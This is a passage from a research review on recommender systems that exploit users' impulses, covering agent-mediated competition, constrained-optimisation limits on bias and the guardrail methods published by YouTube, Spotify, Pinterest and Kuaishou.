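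Zheng and colleagues study a new form of competition, in which a software agent acts for the user, asks several platforms for a recommendation and picks one. The platforms can't change the items, but they can exaggerate how well an item suits the user. If the agent believes their claims, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim a perfect match, because no platform would gain by being the only one to tone down its claims. This holds even though the model rewards a platform more when the chosen item is good. The claims then carry no information, so the agent in effect picks at random and the user gets the average of what all the platforms offer, which can easily be worse than staying with one decent platform.

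The remedy is for the agent to compare each item's claimed value with its actual value after the user consumes it, and to discount that platform's later claims accordingly. Zheng and colleagues prove that if each platform exaggerates by a fairly steady amount, this protects users, provided that there are real gains from choosing more widely and enough time to learn. The learning time grows in proportion to the number of platforms, because the agent has to learn about each one separately. In one of their examples, a user leaves a platform worth 0.5 per item for a market with one perfect platform and many worthless ones, all of which claim to be perfect. With 32 platforms in total, the user averages less than 0.1 per item over the first 16 rounds.

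The researchers also ran simulations with 128 users over 4,096 rounds. In artificial markets, users whose agents didn't check claims did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform, however many platforms there were. When agents checked claims and there were 16 platforms, the average user gained 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, but about a third of users still lost. In markets built from Amazon data on musical instruments, there was no clear average gain. Even completely honest claims wouldn't have produced one at the default settings, because the platforms' offers were too similar to make up for the agent's occasional poor choices. The average gain became positive when the researchers instead estimated value with a model trained on customers' ratings, so the Amazon result depends heavily on how one measures a product's value to a user.

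*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng et al., 2026) found similar problems when language models played the users, their agents and the platforms. The study took real customers from three Amazon product categories and checked whether each customer's agent would find a product that the customer had bought and rated highly. That product was among the candidates about a fifth of the time when users had to commit to one platform first, and nearly nine times out of ten when the agent could ask every platform. But adding more platforms made the product less likely to reach the agent's shortlist and less likely to be bought, because more candidates were competing for the same few places.

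Exaggeration helped platforms in these markets too. Some wrote confident, one-sided recommendations that played down a product's limitations without inventing facts. These platforms supplied a third of the candidates but won 73–78% of the top places. When agents kept a record of how earlier claims had turned out, their share fell to 36–41%, slightly more than a third, and users bought the right product more often.

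Competition between sellers on a single platform can also harm buyers, even when they have no biases. *The paradox of platform recommendations* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025) models a platform that tells some buyers about a second seller of the same product. This pushes prices down, but it also makes buyers more certain of what they are getting and therefore willing to pay more. In niche markets the second effect can be stronger, in which case prices rise and buyers lose overall. Yet the platform has the most reason to make such recommendations in these markets.

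The two studies of software agents are the most encouraging in this area, but they deal with exaggerated claims rather than impulse. Checking works because the agent learns what each purchase was worth to the user. In the model by Zheng and colleagues, it learns the exact value every time. That may be realistic for a guitar that turns out to be badly made. For a clip watched at one in the morning, the agent would have to know whether the user was glad to have seen it, and it could learn no more about that from the user's clicks and viewing time than the platform can.

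## How is the trade-off written as a constrained optimisation problem?

Competition and the fear of losing users restrain a platform only under some conditions, so a platform that wants to stop exploiting biases may have to limit the practice directly. Zhu and colleagues call for such a limit but don't write out the constrained optimisation problem. A short version uses the preference component, a, and the bias-driven component, b.

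### From a limit to a ranking score

Suppose that a platform shows one item at a time and may choose at random, showing item i with probability xᵢ. It wants as much engagement as possible without letting the average of b exceed a limit, ε:

maximise Σ xᵢ(aᵢ + bᵢ), subject to Σ xᵢbᵢ ≤ ε

The standard method is to replace the limit with a charge for every unit of b. The price per unit is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, which can't be negative. This gives an expression called the Lagrangian:

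L = Σ xᵢ(aᵢ + bᵢ) − λ(Σ xᵢbᵢ − ε) = Σ xᵢ[aᵢ + (1 − λ)bᵢ] + λε

The final term, λε, is the same whatever the platform shows. For a given λ, the platform therefore does best by showing the item with the highest value of

score = a + (1 − λ)b

If λ is 0, this is ordinary engagement ranking. At λ = 1/3, an impulsive click counts two thirds as much as a wanted one. At λ = 1, b drops out and the objective is accurate, and above 1, impulse counts against an item.

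The same score works for a slate if each position receives a known share of the user's attention, because sorting by score puts the highest-scoring items where people look most. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* derives a similar rule for guaranteeing groups of creators exposure, in which the multiplier becomes a bonus on the scores of a group's items. Sorting stops being optimal when items affect each other. In Mirror's travel example, the decoy increased clicks on its neighbour, so a platform would have to estimate b for whole lists and compare the lists.

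### An example with three items

| Item | a | b | Engagement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.32 − 0.02λ |
| B | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.36 − 0.14λ |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30λ |

Maximising engagement alone selects C, which the user wants least. C scores highest when λ is below 0.25, B when it is between 0.25 and 1/3, and A when it is above 1/3. C and B tie at 0.25, and B and A tie at 1/3.

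Suppose the platform caps the average of b at 0.10. Showing only B would exceed the cap, and showing only A would leave most of it unused. The best policy shows A one third of the time and B two thirds, which gives an average b of exactly 0.10 and engagement of about 0.347. Mixing A with C can also meet the cap, but it gives engagement of only 0.343.

The multiplier for this cap is 1/3, which is the rate at which engagement rises as the cap is loosened. Loosening the cap from 0.10 to 0.11 would let the platform show B slightly more often and gain 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.0033, in engagement.

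When engagement is plotted against the average of b, the trade-off frontier is two straight lines, one from A to B with a slope of 1/3 and one from B to C with a slope of 1/4. Each extra unit of bias therefore adds less engagement after B than before it. Once the cap reaches 0.30, the platform can show C every time, so the cap has no effect and λ is zero. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) derives the same property for a minimum level of value, where the multiplier is positive only if the system would otherwise fall short.

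A cap that is too tight can also make the user worse off. If we add an item D with a = 0.25 and b = 0 and lower the cap to 0.01, the platform must show D half the time and A the other half, and λ rises to 3.5. The user gets less of what they want (0.275 instead of the 0.30 that A alone would give) to remove a small amount of impulse.

### Finding the right price

The platform chooses ε but has to work out λ. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (2024) gives a simple way to search for λ when a platform wants valuable sponsored listings but has to keep them relevant. The platform first checks whether ranking by value alone produces a relevant enough list. If it doesn't, the platform adds λ times relevance to each score, doubles λ until the list meets the requirement, and then narrows down the exact value. In *Online Ranking with Constraints* (2017), the platform learns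 the multipliers from a sample of sessions and applies them to later ones, which should work as long as the later sessions resemble the sample.

A platform can also adjust the price continually. After each item, it updates λ by the rule

new λ = old λ + η × (b of the item shown − ε)

and resets λ to zero if it would become negative. The step size, η, controls how fast the price moves. With a cap of 0.10, η = 0.1 and λ starting at zero, the platform shows C for 13 rounds, then B for 19 rounds, and then repeats the sequence A, B, B indefinitely. Each B exceeds the cap by 0.04 and each A is 0.08 below it, so two Bs balance one A.

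A fixed weight can't produce this mixture. At λ = 1/3, A and B have the same score, so the score doesn't determine how often to show each. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. No fixed combination of rewards makes the robot learn to do this. The paper proves that continually updating the weights meets such requirements in the long run and comes within a margin of the best possible reward, with a larger margin for larger step sizes. But the updating has to continue after training, because a platform that froze λ in the three-item example would show only A or only B.

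Small steps also have a drawback, because the platform exceeds the cap for longer. Over the first 32 rounds of the example, the average of b is 0.205, about twice the cap. With η = 1, the platform would show C only twice before settling down. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in playlist ranking. Smaller steps led to more consumption when the target was easy to meet but failed to enforce a demanding target.

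### Weights, caps, filters and floors

A cap on the average is one of several ways to limit b. A platform can fix λ in advance and accept whatever average results. It can filter out every item whose b exceeds a threshold and rank the remaining items by engagement. Or it can set a floor, which is a minimum for the average of a. The four methods give these results for items A, B and C:

| Method | What the platform shows | Average a | Average b | Engagement |
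|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, λ = 0.3 | B | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Cap of 0.10 on average b | ⅓ A, ⅔ B | 0.247 | 0.10 | 0.347 |
| Filter removing items with b above 0.10 | A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Floor of 0.25 on average a | ⅜ A, ⅝ B | 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.345 |

The filter is the strictest option here because it applies to every item shown, so a harmless item can't make up for a harmful one. But it treats all items below the threshold the same. An item with a = 0.25 and b = 0.09 would pass the filter and then rank above A, with its impulsive part counted in full.

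The floor leads to the same family of scores as the cap. If μ is the floor's multiplier, the platform ranks by (1 + μ)a + b, which gives the same order as a + (1 − λ)b with λ = μ/(1 + μ). This λ is always below 1, so a floor never makes the platform give up something the user wants merely to reduce impulse, as the overly tight cap did with item D.

The methods differ more when the catalogue changes. Suppose somebody uploads a clip with a = 0.15 and b = 0.40. With the weight fixed at 0.3, the clip scores 0.43 and B scores 0.318, so the platform switches to the clip and the average of b nearly triples. The filter removes the clip. Under the cap, λ rises to about 0.61 and the average of b stays at 0.10, although the platform shows the clip about one time in five.

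Weights and caps can lead to the same policy. Any policy that is best for a positive λ is also best under a cap equal to the average b it produces, so the weight of 0.3 is equivalent to a cap of 0.14. If the platform can mix items freely, every cap also has a matching λ, though the platform may still have to choose the proportions among tied items.

If the platform can't mix, for example because it has to choose a single interface for everyone, using weights can miss the best choice. If B's preference component were 0.21 instead of 0.22, its engagement would be 0.35 and no value of λ would put it first. C would score higher than B at every λ up to about 0.29, and A would score higher at every λ above that. B would still be the best single item under a cap of 0.14. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) explains that, in general, maximising a weighted sum can't find solutions on non-convex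 parts of the frontier.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that such dents are a reason to prefer constraints in deep learning, where the relationship between a model's settings and its results is rarely simple enough to rule them out. They also point out that finding a weight can take many training runs. In one of their examples, getting a network to use half its parameters takes seven runs with different weights, but only one with a constrained method. But on their own example of a dented frontier, the constrained method they illustrate found the solution only with a more elaborate update rule that damps the multiplier's swings.

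Ramirez and colleagues' most persuasive argument for a constraint is that it makes a company easier to hold accountable. If a company states that b will average no more than 0.10, others can check the claim and will notice if the limit changes. A company that lowers λ from 0.3 to 0.2 also relaxes its standard, but the change looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that weights may suit goals that are merely desirable, so the choice depends partly on whether the company regards limiting exploitation as a requirement or as one aim among several.

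### Maximising what users get out of their time

All four methods keep engagement as the goal. Anwar and colleagues instead maximise the enrichment people get from whatever they consume, on the platform or elsewhere.

Recommending the most enriching item isn't enough, because people may not consume it. One of the researchers chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

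Consider a user who gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75 when choosing. One evening the alternative to the platform is scrolling another feed, with an enrichment of 1, a temptation of 6 and so a choice score of 4.75. Another evening it is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 8, a temptation of 2 and a choice score of 3.5. The last two columns show how much enrichment the user ends up with after each recommendation:

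| Recommendation | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Alternative is another feed | Alternative is revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 8 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 2 | 2 |

When the alternative is another feed, the user ignores the documentary, scrolls the other feed and gets 1. The science show is tempting enough that the user chooses it over the other feed and gets 6. On the revision evening, the documentary is the best recommendation because the user turns it down and goes back to work.

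Adding recommendations can also do harm. If the platform shows the cat videos next to the science show, the user picks the cat videos and gets 2 instead of 6.

The platform usually doesn't know what the alternative is, but it can average over the possibilities. If the other feed and revision are equally likely, the documentary gives the user 4.5 on average and the science show gives 6. The documentary becomes the better recommendation once the chance of revision exceeds about 71%.

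Anwar and colleagues prove that a "locally greedy" policy is optimal over any number of rounds. Under this policy, the platform recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment in each round, without planning ahead. They assume that the platform knows everything except which alternative the user currently has.

Users in the model always pick the option with the highest choice score, so recommending a list has the same effect as recommending its highest-scoring item. The proof then uses induction on the number of rounds. Suppose the greedy policy is best for some number of rounds, but the best policy for one more round starts with a different item, X. This policy must be greedy after the first round. If a fully greedy policy would also have reached X, moving X to its greedy position changes only the order and does not reduce expected enrichment. If a fully greedy policy would never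 have reached X, replacing X with the next item in the greedy order gives at least as much expected enrichment. In both cases, the greedy policy does at least as well.

The argument assumes that the order of the items does not matter. In practice it might matter a lot, because watching cat videos one evening could make them harder to resist the next. A platform that is still learning a user's tastes would also have reasons to look beyond the current round.

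The objective differs from ranking by a, even though both are meant to serve what users want. The preference component is part of expected engagement, so a is low for a documentary that nobody opens, however enriching it would be. But a platform that ranks by a ignores what users would otherwise do, and would keep the student from revising. In one set of simulations, where the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by clicks or even by temptation alone gave users more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, because it kept them away from the less enriching alternatives.

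This policy is commercially difficult because a platform that follows it will sometimes have to recommend things in the hope that the user leaves. The objective has no term for what this costs the company.

### Recommending nothing

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, study recommendations for outings, where a bad suggestion costs the user a journey. They define net utility as the benefit of an activity minus the time and money spent on travel. Before ranking the options as usual, the recommender applies one of two filters:

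- **Positive Utility Probability** keeps an activity only if the chance that its net utility is at least zero reaches a threshold.
- **Regret Minimization** keeps an activity only if its expected net utility is close enough to that of the best available option.

If no option passes, the recommender stays silent and people choose for themselves.

Uğurel and Yabe prove, under some assumptions, that an intermediate level of strictness is best. A loose filter lets bad suggestions through, and a very strict one withholds suggestions that would have been better than people's own choices. Average utility at strictness θ is

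U(θ) = p(θ)μ(θ) + (1 − p(θ)) × U₀

where p is the chance that at least one option passes, μ is the average utility of the suggestions made, and U₀ is what people get by choosing for themselves. As θ rises, μ rises but p falls.

The researchers tested the filters on 250 simulated travellers in a grid-shaped city. The recommenders learned from the travellers' feedback for 59 days, and the results come from the sixtieth. A traveller was "made worse off" if their outing had lower utility than the one they took in a matching run without recommendations.

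| Policy | Average utility | Outings with negative utility | No suggestion made | Travellers made worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | n/a |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 39.7% |
| Positive utility filter, threshold 0.3 | 0.214 | 25.6% | 56.3% | 31.4% |
| Positive utility filter, threshold 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% | 32.2% |
| Regret filter | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% | 31.3% |
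| Recommender that knows true preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% | 27.8% |

The filters more than doubled average utility compared with the ordinary recommender. The regret filter closed about half of the gap between the ordinary recommender and one with access to people's true preferences, and cut the share of people made worse off by about 21%. The paper's text gives higher figures, two thirds and 30%, which don't match its tables. The regret filter worked best at a lenient setting, the 95th percentile of expected regret under the ordinary recommender. Stricter settings lowered average utility by rejecting too many good suggestions.

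Nearly a third of travellers were still worse off with either filter. Even the recommender with access to their preferences harmed 27.8%, partly because it didn't account for traffic. Among those harmed, the average loss fell only from 0.387 to 0.351 with the regret filter and barely changed with the other, so filtering mainly reduced the share of travellers harmed.

The results also don't fully fit the theorem, which predicts a single best threshold. The positive utility filter had two peaks, at 0.3 and 0.6, though the second may be noise because there were only five runs per policy.

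The simulation results don't include how much revenue a platform would lose by using the filters, and the travellers' preferences are invented. A video feed also differs from a trip across town, because one bad clip wastes only a few seconds and the harm comes from watching many. A filter that evaluated clips one at a time could pass every clip in a session that the user later regretted.

### What happens when the estimates are wrong

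All of these methods rely on estimates of quantities that platforms can't observe directly, and optimisation makes errors in the estimates worse. Suppose the catalogue contains 100 clips just like C, each with a true b of 0.30, and the platform's estimates of b are correct on average but have a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations too low, at about 0.05.

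The platform knows that the clip's total engagement is 0.40, so it estimates the clip's preference component at 0.35, which is higher than A's. It then shows the clip constantly and reports an average b of half the cap, while the true figure is three times the cap. Setting λ to 1 doesn't help, because the platform's estimate of a is too high.

A partial remedy is to estimate b again for the items the platform shows, using data that played no part in choosing them. This would catch chance errors like the one in the example, but not a method that underestimates b for a whole type of content, such as a survey that always reaches viewers before they regret anything.

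Allowing for uncertainty can also help. Uğurel and Yabe tested 35 variations of their simulation, and both filters beat the ordinary recommender in all but one. In that one, they doubled the recommender's uncertainty about users, and the regret filter rejected many good suggestions. Its average utility fell to 0.065, below the ordinary recommender's 0.083. The positive utility filter, which works with probabilities, still achieved 0.228.

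### Averages and the most susceptible users

A cap on the average of b does not determine how the platform distributes b among users. Mirror's metrics have the same weakness because Zhu and colleagues average their scores over users.

Suppose one user in ten is unusually impulsive, so that C's b is 0.70 for them instead of 0.30, and everything else is unchanged. If the average b over all users is capped at 0.10, the best policy always shows C to the impulsive users. Everyone else sees A eight times out of nine and B otherwise. The average b is exactly 0.10, but for the impulsive users it is 0.70, seven times the cap.

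The same pattern will often appear with other numbers, because the platform uses its allowance wherever a unit of b adds the most engagement, which is often among the people who find it hardest to resist. A cap for each user would prevent this. In the example, it would lower overall engagement by 6%, from 0.372 to about 0.350. It would also require the platform to estimate b for individuals, whose data are much scarcer and noisier.

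Averaging over time raises a similar problem. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* favours targets that a platform can meet over a longer period, because a group of creators can then get its exposure on days when users want its content. But a constraint on impulse averaged in this way would let a platform offset a four-hour binge on Saturday with a quiet week.

### Biases outside the limit

A platform can limit only the biases it measures. Divide b into a measured part, b₁, and an unmeasured part, b₂. The platform's score is then

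a + (1 − λ)b₁ + b₂

Raising λ reduces the reward for measured bias, but unmeasured bias, b₂, still counts in full, as if it were preference. For example, an item with a = 0.12, b₁ = 0.02 and b₂ = 0.22 beats A at every λ, because it has the same measured bias as A and more engagement. A tighter limit therefore shifts the ranking towards unmeasured bias, even if nobody intends it.

For example, a cap on Mirror's Manipulation Score would limit manipulation through the order of a list, but the platform could still change users' tastes over many rounds, because Preference Shift is a separate metric. Neither metric would detect a clip that is compulsive on its own.

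A recommender that plans ahead might even turn b into a. If the platform measures preference again every month, the recommender can satisfy the constraint by changing what people like until their impulsive viewing counts as preferred. Carroll and colleagues' penalty on shifting preferences would protect against this if someone can say which shifts are safe.

### Who chooses ε?

The formulation takes ε as given, but choosing it means judging how much influence is acceptable. A limit of zero is rarely practical, because every ranking has position effects. In the three-item example, the cap of 0.10 allows about 29% of engagement to come from impulse, and the formulation gives no basis for preferring that share to 15% or 40%.

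The definition of b matters just as much, since the chess viewer's nightly hour could use up much of the limit under one standard and none of it under another. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* argues against preventing all preference change, because users often consent to it. A uniform cap on preference shifts would stop a recommender from helping someone who wants to learn to like opera.

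Users could set the limit themselves. Anwar and colleagues suggest letting people choose between their recommender and an engagement-based one, and expect people to choose theirs because the reflective self would make the decision. This seems plausible if people decide in advance, as the experiment with phone limits suggests. Asking them in the middle of a session would work less well.

If the platform chose ε, others would at least have a number to dispute. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that the recommenders of almost all popular platforms are proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to establish manipulation. If the company also estimates b, it can meet even a strict limit by skewing the estimate in its own favour.

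## How do large platforms enforce limits on ranking?

YouTube, Spotify, Pinterest and Kuaishou have each published a method for improving one measure of success without letting others worsen. Engineers call the limit on a secondary measure a guardrail. The four methods resemble the constrained optimisation problem with a cap on b, but each company has simplified the problem to run it on live traffic, and the simplifications affect what the guardrail guarantees.

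### Retuning the weights every day

YouTube's engineers constantly change the models behind its ranking formula. Even a change that seems unrelated to a guardrail, such as a new model input, can push a secondary metric below its required level. Finding new weights by hand for every experiment takes a long time. *ACT* (Chang, Wu et al., 2025) describes a system called Automated Constraint Targeting that finds them automatically.

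The system looks for the smallest weights that satisfy every guardrail:

minimise w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ², subject to Sᵢ(w) ≥ εᵢ for every i

Here Sᵢ is a secondary metric, εᵢ is its minimum level and wᵢ is the weight that adjusts the ranking in its favour. The main metric doesn't appear in the problem. Small weights are meant to keep the ranking close to the original one, which already aims at the main metric. If the original ranking meets a guardrail, that guardrail's weight is zero, just as the multiplier is zero for a cap that has no effect.

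The search has five steps:

1. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube picks two random videos from the candidates and shows them in prominent positions.
2. The model under test scores both videos in each pair.
3. For each trial set of weights, the video with the higher adjusted score wins its pair. The average of the protected quantity over all the winners estimates the metric that those weights would produce.
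4. From a grid of possible weights, the system picks the smallest that meet the guardrails and puts them into the ranking formula.
5. The system repeats the process regularly, for instance every day, and does so separately for the live ranking and for each experiment.

Suppose a guardrail requires half of the winners to be in a certain format, and the formula adds w to the score of every video in that format. There are four pairs, each with one video in the format and one outside it. With w at zero, the video in the format wins one pair and trails by 0.04, 0.12 and 0.25 in the others, so a quarter of the winners are in the format. If the grid search raises w in steps of 0.05, it stops at 0.05, where the format wins a second pair and meets the requirement. If a new model widens the smallest gap from 0.04 to 0.08, the next search will stop at 0.10.

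Chang and colleagues tested the system on a model that predicts long-term user satisfaction. They made a change to the model that they knew would reduce a secondary metric, which they describe only as "a video property". The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with automatic weights. Automatic weights therefore removed about five sixths of the drop, but the remainder was still nearly three times the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves the metric, so the system missed its target if that target was the previous level.

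The other test concerned the balance between video formats. The altered model should have lowered this metric too, but the metric rose by 0.39% with a fixed weight. Automatic weights reduced the change to 0.03%, which was not statistically significant. The paper doesn't report how either correction affected the main metric, so any loss from enforcing these guardrails is unknown.

Across 100 past tests, the estimates from random pairs correlated at 0.82 with the changes that YouTube observed in the video property. This makes the estimates useful but leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. Chang and colleagues give no correlation for the balance of formats.

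The general method can search over several weights jointly, but the live version tunes one at a time to save computation. This works if the metrics are nearly independent. When the researchers reversed the tuning order of their two metrics, the weight for the video property stayed the same. A guardrail on the bias-driven component, b, would probably be harder to tune this way, because b is part of engagement and so is likely to move with many of the other metrics.

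YouTube also uses the guardrails to make experiments easier to interpret. If a new model raises the main metric while a secondary one shifts, engineers can't tell whether the new model is better or whether the shift produced the gain. Holding the secondary metric constant removes this ambiguity. The same approach could help explain a rise in engagement. If a platform could measure b and hold it constant, any gain would have to come from a.

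### Adjusting the price within a playlist

YouTube's weights stay fixed between searches, but Spotify's method changes the weight after every track. Spotify's model builds a playlist one track at a time, and each choice changes its predictions for the next, so it never has a full set of scores to sort.

*Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* adds a rule for choosing tracks to the trained model without retraining it. The main objective is relevance, which the live test measures as consumption. The constraint is that a designated set of tracks must reach a target level. Let c be a track's contribution to the target, for instance 1 if it belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. For each place in the playlist, the system picks the unused track with the highest value of

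relevance + λc

It then updates the multiplier. After k tracks,

λ = λ₀ × exp(−η × [total c so far − k × R/K])

where R is the target for the whole playlist, K is the number of tracks in it, η is the step size and λ₀ is 1. The expression in square brackets shows how far the playlist is ahead of schedule.

Suppose a playlist of ten tracks must include three designated tracks, and η is 1. The schedule is 0.3 designated tracks per place. If the first track is designated, the playlist is 0.7 ahead and λ falls from 1 to 0.50. If the next three aren't, λ rises to 0.67, then 0.90, then 1.22, and designated tracks become steadily more likely to get the next place. Unlike the subtractive rule in the three-item example, this rule never brings λ to exactly zero, so designated tracks keep a small advantage even after the playlist has met its target.

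Spotify tested the method on about a million users in more than 150 countries, re-ranking 600,000 personalised playlists. One group received playlists optimised only for consumption, another received playlists with a fixed weight on the designated tracks, and a third received playlists with the changing multiplier. The designated tracks' share of streams was 3.60% higher with the fixed weight and 5.44% higher with the multiplier than in the first group. The paper reports the difference between these figures as a 1.8% gain.

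According to the paper, this gain had "zero cost to user satisfaction", because total minutes played did not fall. But minutes played is an engagement measure that counts a and b alike. Users also skipped more tracks than the group without the constraint did, by 0.16% with the multiplier and 0.42% with the fixed weight. So the changing multiplier was clearly better than the fixed weight, but the constraint itself may have made users slightly worse off.

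Much of the improvement seems to come from timing. In tests on past data, the method placed slightly more designated tracks in first position, which barely affected consumption there. It placed fewer further down, where consumption rose.

The multiplier resets to 1 for each playlist, so the target applies to every playlist rather than to an average over all users. If a platform could estimate b for each user, a cap on b set this way would stop it from using up its allowance on the most impulsive people. The cap still wouldn't limit how many playlists a person goes through in a night.

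### Choosing weights for each request

Pinterest goes further by adjusting the weights to the user. Its ranking model predicts several responses to each Pin (a saved or recommended image or video), and the Pin's score is a weighted sum of these predictions, as on X. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, Ben Ayed et al., 2026) describes a system that chooses two of the weights anew for every request, one for saves and one for related-Pin impressions, which count the Pins shown to a user as related to another Pin. Together the two predictions make up almost 90% of the final score.

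The system treats these two as competing goals, with no fixed minimum for either:

1. For 1.25% of requests, Pinterest picks the two weights at random from seven possible values each, which gives 49 combinations.
2. A neural network learns from two weeks of this traffic to predict, for a given request and pair of weights, the chance of at least one save (Q_save) and of at least one related-Pin impression (Q_related).
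3. For each new request, the system chooses the pair of weights with the highest value of α × Q_related + (1 − α) × Q_save.
4. Analysts try 25 values of α on a further week of random traffic. For each value, they look only at requests where the random weights happened to match the system's choice, and average the outcomes.
5. They discard every setting that another one beats or equals on both goals and beats on at least one. The remaining settings form the trade-off frontier, from which "stakeholders" choose.

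Changing α requires a new configuration value but no retraining. For the live tests, Zhou and colleagues considered only settings they expected to harm neither goal. People therefore enforced the limit when they chose α, and the system did nothing to restore a goal that fell below its previous level.

They ran one trial with a single α for everyone and another in which α depended on a user's recent activity. Core users had saved something on at least four of the past 28 days. Casual users had been active on at least four of those days, and everyone else was in a third group. The table compares the forecasts with the live results for each group, relative to the existing ranking:

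| Group | α | Saves, forecast | Saves, live | Related-Pin impressions, forecast | Related-Pin impressions, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.07 | +10.34% | +7.62% | +0.49% | +0.10% |
| Casual | 0.14 | +5.04% | +3.36% | +2.53% | +0.58% |
| Casual | 0.18 | +2.36% | +1.90% | +3.26% | +1.02% |
| Core | 0.28 | +0.02% | −0.09% | +0.75% | −0.30% |
| Core | 0.28 | +0.02% | +0.36% | +0.75% | −0.20% |
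| Core | 0.28 | +0.02% | −0.11% | +0.75% | −0.33% |
| Everyone else | 0.17 | +4.87% | +1.70% | +0.50% | +0.13% |
| Everyone else | 0.31 | +3.12% | −1.42% | +2.23% | +0.55% |
| Everyone else | 0.35 | +0.70% | −2.44% | +3.23% | +0.73% |

For casual users, every value of α increased both saves and related-Pin impressions, with some giving many more saves and others somewhat more impressions. For core users, the analysts expected only one value to improve both measures, so they used it in all three versions of the trial. There was probably only one because core users supply a large share of all saves and the old weights already suited them, but the paper doesn't test this.

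Core users received the same policy in all three versions, so the differences between their results also show how noisy the measurements are. The change in saves ranged from −0.11% to +0.36%. Related-Pin impressions fell in all three versions, despite a forecast increase of 0.75%.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise the strong correlations between forecasts and live results, which were at least 0.93 for casual users and for everyone else. But each correlation rests on only three settings, and a correlation can be nearly perfect even when every forecast is too high. That happened in the last group, where two settings that were forecast to increase saves reduced them. A guardrail depends on the actual level of a metric, so forecasts that put the settings in the right order could still lead a company to choose one that breaks the limit.

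Personalisation itself seems to help. Saves rose by 0.12% with personalised weights but fell by 0.24% when Pinterest gave everyone the average of those weights. With a single α of 0.24 for everyone, successful sessions (those with at least one important positive action) rose by 0.13%.

Pinterest's division into groups also suggests a compromise between a single cap on b and a cap for each user. A company could set and check a separate cap for each group.

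### Staying close to a second policy

Kuaishou's method is older and optimises over a whole session. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) aim to maximise total watch time while keeping other responses, such as shares and comments, above minimum levels. They chose watch time as the main objective because it reflects users' attention and is closely related to the number of daily users.

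A weighted sum of the responses worked poorly. Every view produces some watch time, but dozens of views may pass without a share, so the frequent signal drowns out the rare one. A search for the best weights would also require training the system again for each combination. Cai and colleagues therefore trained it in two stages, using reinforcement learning, with a separate model to estimate the future value of each type of response:

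1. A first policy learns to maximise interactions alone. In the live test, these were shares, downloads and comments.
2. A second policy learns to maximise watch time, with a penalty for straying too far from the first.

With one secondary goal, the target for the second policy is

probability of a video ∝ (its probability under the interaction policy) × exp(A/λ)

where A is the video's advantage in expected watch time and λ sets the strength of the constraint. Suppose the interaction policy would choose video X 60% of the time and video Y 40% of the time, and Y's advantage in watch time is greater than X's by 1. If λ is 2, the new policy chooses Y about 52% of the time. If λ is 0.5, it does so about 83% of the time.

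The formula no longer includes the minimum levels from the original problem. Staying close to a policy that gets many shares will usually produce many shares, but the formula does not check the number of shares or tighten the constraint when there are too few. For practical reasons, the researchers also gave every secondary goal the same λ instead of deriving it from a target. In tests on logged data, interactions were highest at a moderate λ, and a much stronger constraint reduced them.

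For the live test, Kuaishou trained the policies for a couple of days and then compared each with its existing ranking:

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of responses | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method did better than the weighted sum on every measure. Comments still fell, which Cai and colleagues attribute to a natural trade-off with watch time. They treat a change in interactions as statistically significant at about 1%, so this fall may be noise. If it was real, the constraint failed for one of the three responses it was meant to protect. Kuaishou nevertheless launched the method fully.

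### What the guardrails protect

| Platform | Main objective | What the limit protects | How the platform enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Predicted long-term satisfaction, in the model tested | An unnamed video property and the balance of formats | Regular search for the smallest sufficient weights |
| Spotify | Consumption | Streams of an undisclosed set of tracks | Multiplier that changes after each track |
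| Pinterest | Saves and related-Pin impressions | The previous level of both | Staff choose from tested settings |
| Kuaishou | Watch time | Shares, downloads and comments | Penalty for departing from an interaction policy |

None of the four sets a cap on a measured bias-driven component. Some of the quantities are probably closer to the preference component than clicks are. Predicted long-term satisfaction seems to be an attempt to estimate that component, and saving a Pin suggests that the user expects to want it later. But people also share things on impulse, and a balance of formats doesn't show why people watch them. Pinterest also monitors negative feedback during its trials, which could catch some unwelcome recommendations.

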